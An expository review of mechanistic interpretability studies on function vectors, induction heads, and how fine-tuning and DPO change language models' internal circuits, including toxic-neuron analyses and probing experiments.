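Copying can't solve most few-shot tasks. If a prompt gives pairs of opposites and then a new word, the answer may appear nowhere in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a mechanism that helps with such tasks. They extracted it as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of one task, such as antonyms, and average each head's output at the last token. Call the average for head $a$ on task $t$ $\bar a^t$.
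2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer match the inputs. The model now gets many more questions wrong.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, but replace one head's output with its average from the first step. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$f(\tilde p \mid a:=\bar a^t)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y].$$

4. Choose the heads with the highest scores across all tasks, and add up their averages for the task in question. The sum is that task's function vector.

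Todd and colleagues used ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. They added the vector to the network's activations about a third of the way through its layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer when given ten correct examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
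| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector also worked in ordinary text. When GPT-J completed a sentence that began with "The word" and gave the word's meaning, the antonym vector raised the share of antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%.

Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect. This suggests that the vector triggers a computation in later layers rather than carrying out the task itself.

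### Disabling each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors in 12 base models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing the heads' outputs with an average over many prompts. Disabling the function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy much more than disabling induction heads did, and the difference grew with model size.

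Disabling induction heads did some damage in the first test, but this result was misleading because, in most models, the strongest function-vector heads also behaved more like induction heads than 90% to 95% of all heads did. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then did about as little damage as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage.

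This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, but they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the difference shrank as models got larger. Long documents repeat names and phrases, which may be why copying helps more there than on few-shot tasks.

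The two mechanisms also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps models develop the more complex mechanism. Removing induction heads during training would test this.

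### Which mechanism supports recognition and which supports learning

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* scores every attention head on task recognition and on task learning. The model has an output vector for each possible label, and a head makes a label more likely when the head's output points in a similar direction to that label's vector. The recognition score is the length of the head's output after it is projected onto the space spanned by the label vectors. The learning score is how much more the head promotes the correct label than the others, divided by the recognition score.

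For example, suppose the vectors for "positive" and "negative" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the correct label is "positive". A head with output (3, 3) has a recognition score of 4.2, but its learning score is 0 because it promotes both labels equally. A head with output (1, −1) has a lower recognition score, 1.4, but a higher learning score, $2/1.4 \approx 1.4$.

On average, the top tenth of induction heads ranked in about the top 20% of heads for recognition but only around the middle for learning. This makes sense because an induction head at the final "Sentiment:" attends to what followed "Sentiment:" in the examples, which includes both labels. The result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's, since a head can contribute to recognition without being indispensable.

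Function vectors are also mainly evidence of task recognition, because they trigger skills the model already has, such as translating a word or naming a capital. But they do more than identify the possible answers, since the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39% to 91% on shuffled prompts, which already show what the answers look like.

Neither result shows how a model might learn an unfamiliar rule. Even a head with a high learning score may pick "positive" because the model could already recognise a favourable review. Copying arbitrary pairs is still the clearest mechanism for learning something new from the prompt, because the weights could not already encode that a particular A goes with a particular B.

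### Old abilities under a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what fine-tuning does to existing abilities by training small transformers on tasks such as counting how often a given letter appears in a string. In one experiment, they pretrained a network to count the letter *a*, with almost no practice on *b*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b* in strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The network could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. The researchers call such a small addition to an old ability a wrapper.

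After fine-tuning, the network no longer reported the number of *a*s when asked. Three tests suggested that it could still count them:

- Pruning: when fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons brought back much of the old behaviour.
- Probing: a linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the activations, though less well after fine-tuning at a higher learning rate.
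- Retraining: the network relearned to count *a* in about 3,000 steps. A control network that had learned only to count *b* needed about 4,500, and a higher learning rate.

Pruning is the strongest of these tests, because deleting a few neurons is unlikely to create the ability to count. The advantage in retraining was modest here but clearer in a second experiment, with models that write simple children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then retrained them on stories with twists. Before retraining, two of the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 12% of their stories, as did a control model pretrained without twists. After 300 steps of retraining, the two fine-tuned models wrote twists in 69% and 81% of their stories, and the control did so in 44%.

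Li and colleagues did not have this control when they retrained their small transformers on interval rules and found that the lost response was still decodable and largely recoverable. The control shows that the fine-tuned story models had kept something useful from pretraining. But all of this fine-tuning was supervised, so the wrapper account may not apply to preference training.

### How DPO reduces toxic output

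In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO, a preference-training method, to make the base model GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones. Its average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

They looked for the cause in the feed-forward layers. If $x$ is the activation vector that enters such a layer, its output is

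$$\sum_i g(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i,$$

where each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The function $g$ keeps the neuron nearly silent unless $x$ points in a similar direction to $k_i$. Before DPO, Lee and colleagues had found neurons whose value vectors promote insults and obscenities. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged. In fact, it hardly changed any of the model's weights, and the cosine similarity between old and new weights was above 0.99 throughout.

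Tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers added up and moved $x$ away from the toxic neurons' keys. Suppose that $k_i\cdot x$ is 0.5 for some prompt, and that each of 10,000 earlier neurons lowers it by 0.0001. It is now −0.5, so the toxic neuron barely activates. Small weight changes can therefore have a large effect on behaviour if their effects add up in the same direction.

When the researchers multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten, the toxicity score returned to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it. The intervention shows that the model could still produce such text, but it doesn't prove that DPO worked mainly by silencing those neurons, because amplifying them could outweigh a change made elsewhere.

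In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of DPO's effect comes from toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set only the toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This produced at most 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Just over half of the neurons moved the model away from toxic text and the others moved it closer, with a small net effect in each layer. Preference training can thus change a behaviour through small shifts in many neurons, which makes the change hard to find by looking for a few responsible ones.

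### Information that a network keeps but does not use

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, and the output depends only on the first. A probe could read the second number perfectly, even though changing it wouldn't affect the output. To show that the network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

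*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, by Li and colleagues, does this for belief states. A belief state is the probability of each hidden state of a source, given the sequence so far, like the predictor's belief about which of two coins it is seeing. In the main experiments, the hidden state had two parts, and post-training rewarded answers that depended on only one of them. The researchers compared the network's decisions after pairs of sequences that gave the same evidence about the rewarded part but different evidence about the unrewarded part. If the decisions differed, the network was still using information about the unrewarded part.

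After SFT, a probe recovered the part of the ignored information that matters for the next token 98% as well as before. But the network's decisions responded to the ignored information only 15% as much as before. Reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty earned the same reward without changing how much the decisions responded to this information.

The difference follows from the KL formula, under which equally rewarded answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. Any information the reference model uses to choose between such answers must therefore affect the ideal tuned model's choice in the same way. SFT has no such constraint, because whoever writes the demonstrations chooses between those answers.

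Probes can also miss information that a network uses. Li and colleagues shrank the probed information to 3% of its original size in a set of artificial activations, then strengthened the later weights so that the function stayed the same. An ordinary linear probe still recovered the information almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.954), but a probe with a penalty on large weights reached only 0.139. A linear probe may also miss information that the network stores in a non-linear form. The size of a change in activations or weights does not reliably show how much the function has changed.

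The researchers also ran controlled reinforcement learning on two Qwen3 base models, with a reward that depended only on the broad class of the answer. With a KL penalty, the models' log-odds between answers of the same class moved away from the base model's, then returned. Without the penalty, the log-odds grew to 10 to 20 times their original size. Small transformers trained without a penalty did the opposite, settling on one answer per class regardless of the sequence. The reward therefore doesn't determine what happens to information that doesn't affect it, and results from small networks may not predict even the direction of the change in a language model. The rewards in these experiments came from a fixed rule rather than from preference judgments.

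### Differences between training methods

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared models of about 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning or DPO. They estimated how much cutting each connection between components would change the loss on mathematics problems that both versions solved. In three pairs that used online reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own new answers, the connections generally became stronger and their importance more evenly spread. In the one DPO pair, the changes were weaker or inconsistent.

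This is weak evidence about DPO, because the DPO pair used a different model from the other three pairs, so the difference could come from the model rather than the training method. The pattern also had exceptions. On one set of college problems, reinforcement learning slightly weakened the average connection in DeepSeek-Math at three of the four answer lengths tested. On a standard mathematics benchmark, importance became less concentrated in a few connections in the DPO pair, as it did in the others. The online methods mostly rewarded correct mathematics, so the study doesn't compare two ways of learning from the same preferences.

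Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, found more similarity between methods. They split the change in each weight matrix into its few strongest directions and a weaker remainder. The same pattern developed under both DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in 12 combinations of model, method and data. Adding only the strongest directions to a base model reproduced most of the visible change in behaviour, while the remainder did little by itself. When the researchers combined parts from two DPO runs, the resulting model behaved most like the run that supplied the strongest directions.

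This is partly expected, since the strongest directions are by definition the largest part of the change. More surprisingly, models restricted to those directions throughout training did not reach the full solution, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The remaining, weaker directions therefore seem to matter for learning, even though they have little effect on their own.

The KL penalty may also explain why DPO spread tiny changes over every layer of GPT-2, while Jain and colleagues' supervised training produced wrappers in a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages large local changes. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different networks and tasks.

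### In-context mechanisms during preference training

None of these studies follows induction heads or function vectors through preference training. Yin and Steinhardt tracked both kinds of head, but only during pretraining. Lee et al. and Yang et al. examined models before and after DPO, but they studied toxicity, which doesn't require learning from examples.

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* comes closest to testing how preference fine-tuning changes this capacity. Li and colleagues gave three pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models sequences from an artificial source that the models had never seen. Probes could read the belief state from both versions about equally well (peak $R^2$ differed by at most 0.05), so the post-trained models still inferred the source's hidden state from context. But the comparison covers post-training as a whole, not preference fine-tuning alone, and the probes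 can't show whether the post-trained models used this information as much as the base models did.

Researchers could study this directly with existing tools. They could extract function vectors from the pre-DPO and post-DPO checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and disable the corresponding heads. They could also insert the pre-DPO vector into the post-DPO checkpoint. If this restored a response that examples no longer produced, the model's later layers could still carry out the task, and the problem would be in how the model forms the vector from the examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the extraction method from examples to other kinds of prompt, so the same study could also check whether DPO affects vectors from examples more than vectors from written instructions.
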